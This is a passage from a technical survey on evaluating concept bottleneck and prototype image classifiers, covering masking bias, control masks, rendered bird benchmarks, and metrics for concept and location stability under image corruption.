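The newest remedy, from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), corrects the network's output instead of changing the image or the network. The paper uses mainly medical data. In one example, a transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible.

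They measured the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean images and on masked ones:

$$D = \sum_c p_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{clean}}(c)}.$$

If a model predicts "tumour" for half of the clean scans but a fifth of the masked ones, then $D = 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.19. An evaluator can calculate $D$ for each concept in the same way, using the shares of images in which the concept is active and inactive. $D$ is zero whenever the overall shares match, so it misses changes that cancel out. If masking switches "curved beak" off in 50 photographs and on in 50 others, $D$ stays at zero, so the evaluator also needs to count individual switches.

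Their correction, MCal, takes the vector of class scores $z$ from a masked image and computes $Wz+b$. They train the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected scores predict the class the model gave the clean image. Since the bias varies with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture, while simpler replacement fills gave inconsistent results.

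Applying MCal directly to concept scores would be risky, though, because it is trained to recover the clean output. If the training images include masked beaks, the trained correction will restore the "curved beak" score and remove the drop that a grounding test is meant to measure. Training only on masks away from the beak would not fully solve this, because a full matrix $W$ can still compute the corrected beak score from the wing and tail scores. A safer version would adjust each score using only that score. For 112 concepts, this restricted correction has 224 parameters, while the full one has $112^2+112 = 12{,}656$, more than the number of photographs in CUB. Sridhar and colleagues found that such a restricted correction worked less well than MCal for classes, so an evaluator would have to check whether it helps at all.

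Recent work also disagrees about dropping tokens. Elisha and colleagues warn that zeroing or discarding tokens disrupts the attention patterns a transformer learned from complete images, which makes its embeddings (internal vectors) unstable. To get a vector for a concept such as "yellow beak" from the image segment that shows it, they passed the whole, unaltered image through the transformer and averaged only the middle-layer patch vectors that overlapped the segment. This gave better concept vectors than the transformer's usual summary token, which draws on the entire image.

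The warning is compatible with Jain and colleagues' results. Isolating a beak by deleting everything else might leave only six of 196 tokens, whereas a grounding test deletes those six and keeps the other 190. A class prediction can also stay the same when the embedding changes in a way that would matter to a concept score. The comparison with the summary token does not show how much damage is done by dropping a few tokens, so the evaluator should measure it by dropping the same number of tokens elsewhere in the image.

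Averaging can't replace a removal test because the beak stays in the image. It helps describe what the network represents in a region, but the tokens have already exchanged information by the middle layer, so the vectors for the beak may contain information about the plumage.

For convolutional networks, Elisha and colleagues used layer-wise masking, which carries the mask through the network and discards activations from the masked area at every layer. This reduces the effect of the artificial edge but requires access to the network's internals. An evaluator who can only submit images has to rely on fills, and should try at least two. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight fill colours, the regions it ranked highest agreed only slightly more than randomly chosen regions would. Elisha and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ranking of explanation methods in their experiments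 stayed the same across five fills. Averages over many images can hide large changes in individual explanations, so a stable ranking of methods does not show that a particular concept's drop is independent of the fill.

### Building a control mask

None of these remedies guarantees a neutral removal, so a grounding test also needs a control mask that applies the same fill to a region unrelated to the concept. If both masks lower the concept's score equally, the test gives no evidence that the score depends on the concept's own region.

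The control has to match the target in area, or the comparison mostly measures how much of the image is missing. For example, Russo and colleagues' system removed concepts from images that a classifier had labelled as macaws. Removing "parrot", "macaw" or "plumage" caused large drops in confidence, while removing "beak" or "eye" caused small ones. A language model's summary of these results suggested that the classifier did not mainly use the beak or eye. But a mask over the parrot covers the beak, the eye and everything else on the bird. Russo and colleagues do record the area of each mask, so readers can at least check for this effect.

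Raman and colleagues used masks over other body parts as controls. On CUB, they blacked out every pixel within 0.3 image widths of a part's position, except pixels closer to another part. A full circle of that radius covers about 28% of a square image, but excluding pixels closer to other parts shrinks some masks more than others. The breast has other parts on most sides, while the beak faces the background, so its mask can extend far beyond the bird. Raman and colleagues found similar trends with other radii and with mean fill, but masks this large approach the level at which Jain and colleagues found that the ResNet's predictions were no longer related to the image. Smaller masks with matched areas would be easier to interpret.

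In a hypothetical photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a bird's beak fits inside a rectangle 30 pixels wide and 14 high. Adding three pixels on every side to hide the outline gives a mask of 36 by 20, or 720 pixels, about 1.4% of the image. The bird's centre is at (125, 120), counting pixels from the top left. The evaluator moves a rectangle the size of the mask to random positions and keeps those that don't overlap the beak mask, match its distance from the bird's centre to within 10 pixels, and match the share of its area that covers the bird to within 15 percentage points.

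| Region under the mask | Centre of mask | Distance from bird's centre | Share of mask on the bird | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak (target) | (60, 80) | 76 | 55% | Target |
| Sky | (25, 25) | 138 | 0% | Reject, too far away |
| Breast | (110, 135) | 21 | 100% | Reject, too central |
| Forehead | (78, 72) | 67 | 65% | Reject, covers 30% of the beak mask |
| Tail tip | (195, 150) | 76 | 50% | Accept |
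| Feet | (120, 196) | 76 | 45% | Accept |

The tail tip and the feet are both suitable controls for "curved beak". The tail tip would be a bad control for "striped tail", so the evaluator needs a separate list of controls for each concept. Several controls per photograph are better than one, because a single patch may cover a cue that the model uses to guess the beak. Recording how much each mask changes the pixel values also helps, because covering a dark tail with black changes little, which would make a comparison with a masked yellow beak unfair even though the areas match.

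The rejected sky position is still worth testing separately. Suppose the beak score falls by 0.30 when the beak is covered, by 0.10 when the tail or the feet are covered, and by 0.01 when the sky is covered. Comparing the beak only with the sky would attribute 0.29 of the fall to the beak, although about a third of the fall comes from covering any edge of the bird.

When image regions are removed by dropping a transformer's tokens, the evaluator should match controls by the number of patches they touch rather than by the area of the rectangle, because every patch the rectangle touches is lost. With 16-pixel patches, the beak rectangle touches six, so the transformer loses 1,536 pixels, more than twice the area of the original mask. The two accepted controls also touch six patches each, but at another position the same rectangle could touch twelve.

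### Rendered birds with removable parts

If an image is rendered, an evaluator can remove a part without choosing what to fill the gap with. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset of computer-generated birds built from interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. To remove a beak, the evaluator renders the same scene without it, so whatever lies behind the beak appears in its place, with no patch, blur or artificial edge.

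The benchmark has 50 classes and 500 test images. The evaluator can remove one part at a time, measure its importance by the change in the model's output, and compare an explanation with these measurements. Elisha and colleagues used the benchmark alongside ordinary pixel removal because it reduces the mismatch between altered images and training images. They scored explanations on whether they covered all the important parts, covered only those parts, and distinguished between classes.

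Rendering a bird without a beak does not automatically remove the mismatch with the training images. Unless those images include birds with missing parts, the beakless bird may differ from them as much as a bird with a grey rectangle on its face does. For a concept test, the evaluator should check whether the training set includes such birds and whether their labels are correct, since a beakless bird still labelled as having a beak would again train the model to predict parts that are not visible.

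The rendered birds are cartoon-like, and each part comes in a few fixed versions, whereas real plumage varies with age, sex and light. A model trained on randomly combined parts also has fewer correlations for inferring a hidden beak than one trained on real species. Good grounding on rendered birds would therefore show that a model design can learn to use the right part, but the evaluator would still need photographs to test whether a particular classifier of real birds does so.

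## Measuring whether the same concepts stay active

Running a model on a clean image and on its altered copy produces two lists of concept scores. Some metrics compare only which concepts are active in each list, meaning which ones score above a threshold. Others, such as rank correlation and distance, use the scores directly and need no threshold. A model can look stable on one metric and unstable on another, so it helps to know what each metric leaves out.

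### Comparing two active sets

Let $A$ be the active set on the clean image, $B$ the active set on the altered copy, and $n$ the number of concepts in the model. Jaccard similarity takes the concepts that are active on at least one of the two images and gives the share that are active on both:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets). If both sets are empty, the formula gives 0/0, so the evaluator should count such images separately.

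Top-$k$ overlap uses a fixed number of concepts in place of a threshold. If $T_k(c)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring concepts in the score vector $c$, and $c'$ is the score vector for the altered copy, then

$$V_k(c,c') = \frac{|T_k(c)\cap T_k(c')|}{k}.$$

The concept flip rate is the share of all concepts that switched on or off:

$$F(A,B) = \frac{|A\setminus B| + |B\setminus A|}{n},$$

where $A\setminus B$ contains the concepts that the model lost and $B\setminus A$ contains the ones it added.

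Suppose a model has 112 concepts, of which 10 are active on the clean image, 10 on the corrupted copy, and 8 on both. With one threshold for all concepts, the active concepts are also the 10 highest-scoring ones on each image. Corruption turns two concepts off and two others on, which makes four flips. The last column of the table shows the same metrics for two sets with no concepts in common.

| Metric | 8 of 10 shared | None shared |
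|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0 |
| Top-10 overlap | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Agreement over all concepts, $1-F$ | 108/112 = 96% | 92/112 = 82% |

The 96% is the least informative of these numbers. Like average concept error, it improves with every absent concept that stays off. Even if the model replaced every active concept with a different one, agreement would still be 82%. Jaccard and top-$k$ overlap ignore the concepts that stay off. When the two sets have the same size, $J = V_k/(2-V_k)$, so the overlap of 0.80 and the Jaccard of 0.67 describe the same result.

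Papers also differ in how they define flip rate. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the average number of flipped concepts, without dividing by $n$. Its bird experiments used 15 concepts by default, so four flips would be 27% of the list, compared with 3.6% of a list of 112. The flips were also counted inside the image generator that produced the test images, so the rate measures how much the concepts in the picture changed. The paper uses a separate distance to measure how much the CBM's own scores changed.

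In their results, fewer flipped concepts came with more changed predictions. When they added strong noise to the generator's input, an average of 4.1 concepts flipped, and the CBM changed its predicted species for 93.2% of images. When they deliberately switched five concepts, it changed only 80.1% of its predictions. The distance between the CBM's score vectors matched this order, at 4.84 for the noise and 3.61 for the switched concepts. Zhang and colleagues explain that a CBM relies mainly on the concepts that matter for its task, whereas a flip count gives every concept equal weight. Jaccard and top-$k$ overlap also weight concepts equally. An evaluator who cares about the prediction can weight each flip by the size of that concept's weight in the class predictor.

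### Concepts lost and concepts added

Equal Jaccard scores can hide opposite kinds of change. In the invented cases below, both photographs have 10 active concepts before the alteration.

| | Blurred photograph | Noisy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Active after the alteration | 5 | 20 |
| Kept from the clean image | 5 | 10 |
| Lost | 5 | 0 |
| Added | 0 | 10 |
| Jaccard similarity | 5/10 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

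The explanation for the blurred photograph lost five of the original ten concepts and added none. If the blur erased the stripes and spots that those five concepts describe, the model behaved as it should. The explanation for the noisy photograph kept all ten but added ten more that the model had not found in the clean image, perhaps including "spotted breast" because of the speckles. A user who reads that explanation cannot tell the new concepts from the old ones.

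Two more shares are therefore worth reporting beside the Jaccard score. The share of the original concepts that are kept is $|A\cap B|/|A|$, which is 0.5 for the blurred photograph and 1.0 for the noisy one. The share of concepts in the new explanation that were not in the old one is $|B\setminus A|/|B|$, which is 0 for the blurred photograph and 0.5 for the noisy one. Top-$k$ overlap cannot show this difference because it always compares two sets of the same size. Every lost concept is replaced by an added one, even if the altered image supports no new concept.

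### Using the scores themselves

Rank correlation compares the order of the concepts on the two images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used it alongside top-$k$ overlap to compare explanations based on input features. The usual version is Spearman's. If no scores are tied and $d_i$ is the change in concept $i$'s rank,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

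It equals 1 when the order stays the same, and it is about 0 for two unrelated orders.

When most concepts are absent, rank correlation can be misleadingly low or high. Suppose the top 10 of 112 concepts keep their exact order, while noise randomly reshuffles the other 102, whose scores are all close to zero. The explanation a user sees has not changed, but the expected correlation is only about 0.24. Now suppose a sparser model gives exactly zero to the same 100 concepts on both images. Even if the alteration randomly reorders the 12 active concepts, Spearman's correlation, in the version that allows for ties, is above 0.99.

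*A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) describes the second problem for explanations that score pixels. Two random positive vectors of 784 numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries is set to zero. The paper recommends leaving out the pixels that could not have mattered. The equivalent for concepts is to compute the correlation only over those active on at least one of the two images.

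Distances measure how far the scores moved. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the length of the change by the length of the original vector:

$$D(c,c') = \frac{\lVert c-c'\rVert}{\lVert c\rVert}.$$

They added faint noise to the images given to a label-free CBM, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in normalized pixel values. On CUB, $D$ was 0.171, while accuracy was 74.4% with the noise and 74.2% without it. On CIFAR-100, $D$ was 0.138 and accuracy again barely changed. After they trained the concept layer to resist such changes, $D$ fell to about 0.010 on CUB and 0.003 on CIFAR-100.

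A 17% change is surprisingly large for noise well below one step on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. Before interpreting such a figure, an evaluator should process the same unaltered image twice. Any distance between those two results comes from the procedure, for example retraining the concept layer. The distance doesn't show which concepts changed. A $D$ of 0.171 could come from small shifts in hundreds of absent concepts or a large shift in one active concept.

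Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths. Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, reported it next to the relative distance, for images altered by an algorithm that searches for harmful small changes. With pixel changes of at most 8/255, a label-free CBM for skin lesions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 and a relative distance of 0.37. One number suggests that the concepts hardly moved and the other that they moved by more than a third, but they are nearly the same measurement. For two vectors of equal length,

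$$D = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)},$$

so a cosine of 0.93 corresponds to a distance of about 0.37. On CT scans of lungs, the model scored 0.77 and 0.67. Hu and colleagues call the relative distance a "Concept Faithfulness Score", which is a confusing name because lower values are better, and because it measures change without testing what a score depends on.

Cosine similarity adds information when the concept-score vectors differ in length. Suppose fog multiplies every concept score by 0.6, and the ten active concepts scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the clean image. Their new scores lie between 0.36 and 0.48, so with a threshold of 0.5 the active set is empty and the Jaccard similarity is 0. The order and proportions of the scores are unchanged, so rank correlation, top-10 overlap and cosine similarity all equal 1. The relative distance is 0.4. Someone who saw only the three values of 1 would not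 know that no concepts remain active.

A large constant in the scores causes the opposite problem. Scores might all lie close to 0.25, for example, when a model uses image-text similarities directly. Suppose present and absent concepts then differ by about 0.02. If an alteration moves each score up or down by 0.02, the relative distance is only about 0.08, but the change could replace most of the top 10. Subtracting each concept's average score on clean images before calculating the distance removes most of this effect.

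### Setting the threshold

The evaluator should choose the threshold on clean validation images and then keep it fixed. For a CBM with concept labels, this can be the value that best separates present from absent concepts. For a label-free CBM, it can be the value that gives a chosen average number of active concepts, such as ten per image. Choosing a new threshold for each corruption to keep the average at ten would hide losses like the one in the fog example.

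Models should also have similar numbers of active concepts when they are compared, because larger sets overlap more by chance. If one model activates 10 of 112 concepts and another activates 56, two unrelated sets have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05 in the first model and 0.33 in the second. The evaluator can adjust one model's threshold until both activate the same average number of concepts on clean images. If the averages then differ on corrupted images, the evaluator should report the difference, not correct it.

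Matching does not help with concepts whose scores are close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. The evaluator can instead count a flip only when a score moves from above 0.6 to below 0.4, or the reverse, and list the remaining crossings as borderline. The evaluator can also repeat the analysis at thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the Jaccard similarity is 0.8 at one threshold and 0.5 at another, the result depends too much on the threshold to support a claim about the model.

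Top-$k$ sets have the same weakness at the boundary between rank $k$ and rank $k+1$. If the scores at these ranks are almost equal, even a slight alteration can swap the two concepts. Lai and colleagues' definition of stability comes close to testing the gap between these scores directly, because it requires the top-$k$ overlap to stay high when noise is added to the concept vector itself.

### How much overlap to expect anyway

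A Jaccard similarity of 0.6 means little without knowing what unrelated images would score. The simplest comparison is with random sets. Two random sets of $k$ concepts from a list of $n$ share $k^2/n$ concepts on average, so their Jaccard similarity is roughly

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/n}{2k-k^2/n} = \frac{k}{2n-k}.$$

For sets of 20 from 112, this is 20/204, or about 0.10. The table gives the values for three set sizes.

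| Active concepts out of 112 | Jaccard | Top-$k$ overlap | Agreement over all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 84% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 71% |
| 56 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |

Overlap between random sets is a low baseline because some concepts are more common than others. If most birds in a collection have black eyes, "black eye" will appear in most active sets and raise the overlap between any two photographs. A baseline computed from pairs of different real images accounts for this. The next table gives invented Jaccard similarities for two models, each with about ten active concepts per image.

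| Clean photograph compared with | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Its own corrupted copy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Another clean photograph of the same species | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| A clean photograph of another species | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A random set of the same size | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both models score 0.70 under corruption. But in model P, the concepts active for the corrupted copy match the original's no better than those for a different bird of the same species. They may have stayed active only because the model could still recognise the species, a shortcut that class-level labels encourage. Model Q retained some information specific to the photograph. Its lower same-species score could reflect real differences in pose and plumage, but erratic scoring would also lower it, so the evaluator should check the concepts against per-image labels.

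Comparing photographs of different species helps detect a model whose explanations hardly depend on the image. A model that lists the same ten concepts for every photograph has a perfect Jaccard similarity under any corruption, but also between a sparrow and a gull. Corruption can make an otherwise normal model behave similarly. To test for this, the evaluator compares corrupted photographs of different species with one another. If their overlap rises from 0.15 to 0.60 as fog thickens, the model is increasingly listing the same concepts regardless of species.

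### A test on fifteen corruptions

In May 2026, Uyterlinde and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare their hyperbolic CBM with a label-free CBM on CIFAR-100-C. Hyperbolic space is a curved geometry in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which makes it suitable for tree-like hierarchies. Each concept has a cone in this space. General concepts such as "animal" have wide cones, specific ones such as "dog" have narrower cones, and a concept is active when the image falls inside its cone. The score is

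$$a_i = \max\left(0,\; \eta - \frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\right),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the image's angle from the axis of the cone, $\omega_i$ is the angle from the axis to the edge of the cone, and $\eta$ sets how strict the test is.

Most scores are exactly zero, so the active set is the concepts with non-zero scores. This set depends on the choice of $\eta$. Uyterlinde and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1.4 for CIFAR-100, after finding that 1.372 best separated related pairs of words, such as "cat" and "Persian cat", from random pairs. The same procedure worked poorly on CUB, where they chose $\eta$ using validation images instead.

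The researchers set the label-free CBM's threshold so that its average number of active concepts matched the hyperbolic model's, then compared each model's active concepts on clean and corrupted images. The label-free model's Jaccard similarity fell to about 0.3 on noise corruptions. The hyperbolic model had a Jaccard similarity about 0.3 higher when averaged over the corruption categories, and was more accurate under 13 of the 15 corruptions.

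These main results come from severity 1, the mildest level. In the appendix, which covers all five severities, the hyperbolic model stayed above 0.7 even at severity 5, with a gap of about 0.35 between the models, so its advantage is not limited to mild damage. But a high score at severity 5 is harder to interpret, because strong corruption of such small images may remove the evidence for some concepts. Uyterlinde and colleagues call severity 3 the tipping point for accuracy, so the active sets stayed largely the same at levels where classification was already getting worse.

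The cause of the gap is less clear. The hyperbolic model uses the HyCoCLIP network. The paper describes the baseline in the corruption test only as Euclidean, but identifies the one in its test of concept hierarchies as ordinary CLIP trained on the same 20 million image-text pairs. If the corruption test used the same baseline, the two models differ in their underlying network as well as in how they activate concepts. In the hierarchy test, the researchers also ran both activation methods on HyCoCLIP and found a large advantage for the cones. They report no such comparison for corruption, so the stability gain could come from the network, the cones or both.

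The baseline also differs from the label-free CBM described earlier, which learns a concept layer. Uyterlinde and colleagues describe their version as having no learned layer and scoring each concept by the cosine similarity between image and phrase. If many of those scores are nearly equal, the threshold will fall among them, and slight noise will change which concepts count as active. The result would then reflect the choice of threshold more than how well the network recognises concepts in noisy images. Reporting how many concepts score near the threshold in each model would help show whether this is happening.

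Sparsity matching can itself reduce accuracy. In a separate test on clean CIFAR-100 images, keeping only the highest scores reduced the label-free model's accuracy from 39.7% to 25.0% at a budget of five concepts, but only from 55.4% to 55.1% at a budget of 20. With very small sets, the active concepts therefore leave out information that the class predictor was using, so their stability is only part of the explanation's stability.

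General concepts could favour the hyperbolic model, since "animal" is easier to keep active through noise than "striped tail". The researchers removed roughly the most general fifth of the concepts from both models, but the remaining ones still differ in how general they are. Matching the number of active concepts does not control for this, so it would help to also measure overlap with images of other classes. The accuracy result also needs a comparison with clean images. The hyperbolic model's best accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 was 72.2%, against 67.9% for the label-free model on ordinary CLIP, so some of its lead under corruption probably existed before any corruption.

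Suitable metrics for explanation stability already existed when Uyterlinde and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no prior work had standardized one for CBMs. Lai and colleagues had defined top-$k$ overlap for CBM concept vectors two years earlier. They also published code for computing it, and Hu and colleagues used the same formula in 2025. For prototype models, *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) had introduced a stability score based on whether a prototype matches the same body part after an alteration.

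The claim is true only in the narrower sense that researchers had not agreed on one metric. Lai and colleagues defined stability through top-$k$ overlap but reported relative distances in their main results, and Hu and colleagues gave that distance a new name. Four months after the hyperbolic CBM paper, Zhang and colleagues used flip counts and unscaled distances. No general formula converts one of these measures into another, so comparing models across the papers requires the original concept scores.

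## Tracking where in the image a concept is found

The metrics in the previous section use only concept scores, so they can't detect when a concept is found in a different part of the image. For example, "curved beak" might score 0.90 on a clean photograph because of the beak, and 0.90 on a noisy copy because of a bent twig. The concept would be perfectly stable by all of those metrics. To detect the change, the evaluator needs to know where the concept was found in each image.

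### Three ways to locate a concept

Prototype models already compute a map for each prototype. In ProtoPNet, a concept's location is usually the map's peak, the cell of the 7-by-7 grid with the highest similarity to the prototype. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, so the evaluator either enlarges the map to the size of the image or just rescales the coordinates of the peak. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) rescales the coordinates. It also makes the values for all prototypes add up to 1 in every cell, so one region can't strongly activate several prototypes at once.

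Carretero and colleagues describe the image patch at the peak as the exact evidence for the prototype. That is true of the cell in the network's last feature map, but in a deep network that cell can depend on most or all of the photograph. The layers also blur information about position. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang and colleagues compared the pattern of similarity between positions in a shallow layer, which retains the layout of the image, with the pattern in a deep layer. In a ResNet34 the two patterns matched by only 12.4%. Adding a training term that penalised the mismatch raised this to 70.8%.

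A heatmap can also account for the whole prediction without showing which pixels led to it. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) splits a trained classifier's weights for each class into a few prototypes. The prototypes' maps, averaged over all positions, add up exactly to the class score. But the maps assign the score to cells of the last feature map, and don't show which pixels determined each cell.

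The problem is worse in vision transformers, where every patch can exchange information with every other. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested this by passing each explained region through the network alone, with all other patch tokens removed. On CUB, accuracy fell by 33 points for two part-based classifiers, by 40 and 48 points for transformer versions of ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer, and by 82 points for ProtoViT, which left it almost at chance. Some of the loss could arise because these networks had never processed a region alone. But retraining the last layers on isolated regions recovered only some of the lost accuracy, so much of the evidence credited to a part probably came from elsewhere in the image.

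Tomczyk and colleagues then built a classifier that encodes each part only from its own patches. In their illustrated examples, existing models still assigned a part 75% to 95% of its evidence after a patch of average colour had replaced it, while their model assigned it 3%. They report that its parts are also more stable than those of competing methods. A separate step outlines the parts using features from an ordinary transformer, so damage elsewhere in the photograph could still shift an outline, though it can't add evidence inside one.

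The second way to locate a concept is to use a network whose features each depend on a small patch of known size. BagNet-33, which Saralajew and colleagues used in their audit of CUB, has features that depend on 33 by 33 pixels, with neighbouring patches 8 pixels apart. Counting rows and columns from 0, the patch for column $v$ and row $u$ has its centre at

$$(16+8v,\; 16+8u).$$

A peak in column 10 and row 5 therefore comes from the patch centred on pixel (96, 56), and nothing outside that patch can have affected it. This is the most trustworthy of the three methods, but it only works for networks built this way.

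Occlusion works on any model. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) divide the photograph into a grid, cover one square at a time and rerun the concept predictor. They place the concept at the square that gives the lowest score when covered. A 7-by-7 grid takes 49 extra runs per photograph.

The result reflects what the model responds to, but the method always returns a square, even when no square matters. If the "curved beak" score is 0.90 on the whole photograph and the lowest of the 49 scores is 0.88, the highlighted square is close to meaningless, so the evaluator should report the size of the fall with the location. The method can also fail when the image contains duplicate evidence. Covering one of two red wings may leave the "red wing" score unchanged, and the lowest score then belongs to an irrelevant square. The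 fill colour also affects the scores, as it does with any mask.

Mirhaji and colleagues use these highlights to show people new to a field, such as bee identification, what a concept looks like. If the predictor infers pollen on the hind legs from the colour of the thorax, the highlight will correctly mark the part of the image the predictor used but mislead the learner about what the concept looks like.

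### Testing whether the location is right

PCK, short for "percentage of correct keypoints", is the share of peaks that fall within a set distance of the annotated part. If $q_i$ is the peak for one concept in one photograph, $k_i$ is the keypoint of the matching body part, and $L$ is a reference length, then

$$\mathrm{PCK}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{\lVert q_i-k_i\rVert}{L}<\alpha\right],$$

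where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take a beak at (60, 80), with $L = 224$ and $\alpha = 0.15$. A peak at (72, 96) is 20 pixels away, or 0.09 of the reference length, and counts as correct. A peak at (100, 110) is 50 pixels away, or 0.22, and does not.

Comparing two papers requires checking the reference length each one uses. Saralajew and colleagues say they divide by the diagonal of the box around the bird, but their formula divides by 224, the width of the cropped image. At $\alpha = 0.15$, the formula allows about 34 pixels, matching the figure they give. If the box filled the image, dividing by its diagonal would allow about 48 pixels.

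A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so random peaks would score roughly 0.07, or less for parts near the edge. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the circle covers up to 79%. The audit's models score about 0.95 at that setting, but this is very weak evidence that they locate parts accurately, because a peak near the middle of the image is almost always close enough.

PCK cannot score concepts that have no keypoint, such as "large bird", so Saralajew and colleagues excluded overall size, shape and main colour. For eyes, legs and wings, they used whichever visible keypoint was nearer to the peak. They scored a concept only if it was present, the annotator was fairly certain of it, the part was visible and the model had detected the concept. PCK therefore covers only correct detections.

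### Testing whether the location stays the same

The stability score that Huang and colleagues proposed for prototypes compares a photograph with a noisy copy. The evaluator draws a box of 72 by 72 pixels around a prototype's peak and lists the annotated body parts inside it. This list is a vector $o^{p_j}(x)$ with a 1 for every part in the box and a 0 for every other part. The score is the share of images on which the list stays the same, averaged over all $M$ prototypes:

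$$S_{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_{c(j)}|}\sum_{x\in I_{c(j)}}\mathbf{1}\{o^{p_j}(x)=o^{p_j}(x+\xi)\}.$$

Here $I_{c(j)}$ contains the test images of the class to which prototype $p_j$ belongs, and $\xi$ is the noise.

The consistency score, a companion measure that needs no added noise, is the share of prototypes that land on the same body part in different photographs of their class. A prototype passes if one part lies in its box in at least 80% of those photographs. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo had the same part in its box 97% of the time, while another moved between the wing, the belly and the feet.

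The stability score does not account for how similar the prototype and the patch are. The table shows an invented head prototype on a clean photograph and three altered copies.

| Image | Peak (row, column) | Parts in the box | Similarity | Same parts? | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 2) | Beak, forehead, crown, left eye | 4.0 | | |
| Copy A | (2, 2) | Beak, forehead, crown, left eye | 1.0 | Yes | 75% |
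| Copy B | (4, 5) | Left wing | 3.9 | No | 2.5% |
| Copy C | (2, 3) | Forehead, crown, left eye, nape | 3.9 | No | 2.5% |

In copy A, the prototype still matches the same part, but its similarity falls sharply. The stability score counts this as a success, although the prototype now contributes little to the prediction and might drop out of the explanation. In copy B, the similarity hardly changes, but a prototype that matched a head now matches a wing, which an evaluator who looked only at similarities would miss.

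Copy C shows how strict the score is. The peak moved by one cell and is still on the head, but the lists differ because the box lost the beak and gained the nape. A jump from the left wing to the right one also counts as a change, because CUB annotates them as separate parts. The score is lenient when a prototype responds to the background, because its list is empty. If the peak moves from the sky to a leaf, the list is still empty and the prototype counts as stable. Reporting the share of empty lists would reveal this problem.

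### From fragile similarities to a set of measurements

Work on this problem began with similarity rather than location. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) examined whether similarity in ProtoPNet matches similarity as people see it. The faint noise in their experiment, described earlier, was adversarial, meaning that an algorithm designed it to do as much damage as possible. The compression result is more worrying for everyday use, because photographs are saved as JPEGs without anyone intending an attack. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that similarity inside the network differs from similarity as people see it.

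Huang and colleagues scored several designs on where they find concepts in the image. Their main results use random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and adversarial noise gave consistent results. This standard deviation is about 51 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about 11 if the noise is added after the usual normalisation, so researchers should report which they used. The table gives their results on CUB for models built on a ResNet34.

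| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0% |

ProtoPNet's list of parts changed in almost half of all cases. Huang and colleagues point out that more accurate models tend to have higher stability scores, which is plausible for a design that classifies by matching parts. But there are exceptions, so accuracy can't replace measuring stability. With a VGG19 network, TesNet is more accurate than ProtoPool (81.4% against 78.4%) but less stable (58.2 against 62.7).

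ProtoTree's last place in stability seems at odds with a study that Nauta and Seifert describe, in which researchers cropped or rotated test images. ProtoPNet then detected different prototypes, some of them from other classes, while ProtoTree made the same sequence of decisions. The two studies altered images differently, and they also measured different things. ProtoTree's decisions depend on which prototypes count as present, while the stability score depends on where each one peaks, so a model can keep making the same decisions even as its peaks move around the bird.

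Measuring both at once is the purpose of an evaluation suite from Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. Three of its measurements compare a prototype on the original and the altered image:

- Location change is the number of grid cells between the two peaks, counted along rows and columns. Copy B above moved two rows and three columns, so its location change is 5.
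- Activation change is the change in similarity divided by the original similarity, which is 75% for copy A.
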